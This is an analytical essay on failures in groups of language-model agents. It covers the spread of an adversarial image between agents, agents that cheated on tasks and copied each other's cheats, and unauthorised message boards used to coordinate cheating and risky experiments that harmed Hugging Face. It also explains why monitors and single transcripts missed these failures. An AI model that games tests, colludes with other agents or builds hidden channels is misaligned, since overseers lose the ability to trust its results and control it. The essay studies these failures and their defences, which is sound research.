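Attacks can spread from agent to agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Gu and colleagues in which one hostile image spread through networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, the image would reach a million agents in 20 steps. Epidemics and computer worms spread in a similar way, so this pattern of growth is not unique to language models.

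### Two ways of sorting group failures

Researchers had begun to classify failures in groups of agents well before the Hugging Face incident. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents and found 14 failure modes in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Only misalignment between agents requires more than one agent by definition. In the other two categories, an agent can fail much as it would alone, for example by submitting unchecked work.

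Even failures between agents may have familiar mechanisms. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied these 14 categories to agents that consult stronger models. On coding tasks, many failures involved an agent ignoring the advice it received. This requires an adviser, but a chat model can also ignore a user's advice. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), agents working together often acted on unconfirmed assumptions about the task, such as its layout. An agent working alone can do the same, but these agents each had a partner they could have asked.

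Cemri and colleagues improved performance by redesigning the team of agents without changing the model, and they compare the agents' failures with those of human organisations. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar comparison, but argues that some failures of human teams may be more common among language-model agents. It also separates existing failures that become more or less likely when agents interact from failures that arise only through interaction. This is close to the distinction between amplified and new failures.

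Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but fail to cooperate, conflict when they have different goals and fail to cooperate, and collude when they cooperate but people don't want them to. The list deliberately includes both risks that are new in groups and risks that are merely harder to manage there, so inclusion doesn't show that a failure is new.

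Hammond and colleagues discuss emergent agency, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound although no single termite can. In early 2025, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence of group abilities, but much less that the group had a goal of its own. Agents given impossible tasks were already trying to pass them by cheating, and the group pursued the same aim. Termites build a mound without any of them planning it, but this group had explicit plans, a coordinator and written assignments, so it looked more like an organisation than a new agent with its own purpose.

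### Copies of one model with a channel

A sceptic could reply that this was ordinary specification gaming by copies of one model that could communicate, and much of the evidence supports this. Agents were looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, and about 95% of them ran on the same model. They often understood terse messages at once, possibly because copies of a model working on similar tasks share much of their context. OpenAI's agents had also been setting up unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the July board was not a one-off.

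The reply is less convincing for the agents that ended their own runs. Specification gaming usually raises an agent's own score, while these agents gave up whatever chance of success they had left. Their low expectations and their training to collaborate may explain why they agreed. But their agreement would have achieved nothing without other agents to use the results, so the channel was part of the mechanism. Similarly, a bank run consists of ordinary withdrawals, but it happens only when many customers react to each other.

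Using copies of one model also weakens checks. Suppose three agents review the contract for the traveller's conference, and each misses a bad clause 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If they always miss the same clauses, all three will miss it 10% of the time, and the extra reviewers add nothing. Hammond and colleagues warn of such correlated failures because many agents may rely on a few similar models. People who aren't copies of each other can also share a blind spot, as two accountants who trained at the same school might.

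Vaid found a different problem with copies of the same model in an experiment where the reviewer and the workers all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the workers that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The model could usually recognise a cheat when reviewing code, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why it cheated when writing code.

### Collusion and herds

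Economists generally use "collusion" for secret cooperation at someone else's expense, such as firms agreeing to keep prices high. The agents cooperated in ways that harmed Hugging Face and went against OpenAI's instructions, but they rarely tried to hide their cooperation from people. A cartel can also fall apart when one firm undercuts the others, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents exploiting the group's work while holding back their own.

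Collusion has precedents among simpler programs. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up without language or a message board.

Vaid's results look more like herd behaviour, in which people do something because others are doing it. People break rules more readily after seeing others do so, and the agents likewise seemed to treat an accepted cheat as permission. But the record they saw also contained working code for a problem where every honest solution failed, so an agent may have copied the cheat because it was useful, regardless of what the group seemed to approve of.

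Groups of agents can also converge on false beliefs. The agents at OpenAI inferred from a paper that the scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, but OpenAI was not using such a check. New agents picked up the belief from the board, and hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smaller case, in which agents criticised each other's forecasts and a correct minority view disappeared, as also happens in human committees.

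### Isolating the agents

For groups, the removal test means isolating the agents from each other. Isolation would have prevented the division of labour at OpenAI and made the self-sacrificing experiments useless, but agents would still have tried to cheat on impossible tasks. A subtler version of the test shows an agent a cheat presented as its own instead of another agent's. The agent does much the same in either case, so copied cheating largely doesn't depend on the cheat coming from another agent.

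The prediction test gives some support for calling group failures new. When the record contained no accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Terra cheated more often than GPT-4.1 (17% vs. 9%). After one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated more often (86% vs. 58%). Testing each model without a teammate's cheat would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order. However, evaluators can find this out without a real group by giving one agent a record with a planted cheat, as Vaid did.

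Some old fixes work on groups if people apply them early. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which is also a sensible defence against a single agent that games its tests. Rejecting code that cheats helps less if other agents can still read it. Similarly, when OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the package store on 6 July, the move erased an earlier message board, but agents could still communicate through the new store and built another board within days. The old remedy of separating users would have worked better than deleting their messages.

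People can often detect copied cheating in one agent's code, but no single transcript would have shown how the work at OpenAI fitted together, so Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. Ordinary error reports may not help either, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that groups of agents often finish a failed task without producing any error signal. In *MASIF* (2026), two people checked 45 group runs and found 21 failures that a model judge had missed, but only five of the 21 were spotted by both people.

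Each of these mechanisms has a precedent in human groups, and some have one in software. Engineers often install an update on one server first, so that if that server crashes, the others keep running. The agents' risky experiments followed the same logic, but nobody had authorised them.

Copied cheating is an amplified failure, because text in the prompt can push a single agent towards cheating in much the same way. A group can also learn from experiments that end its members' runs. This is new compared with any single agent, because at least one agent must take the risk and another must use the result, but human organisations already learn this way. It remains unknown whether language-model agents can form a group with a goal that none of its members has, and the Hugging Face incident does not show that they can.
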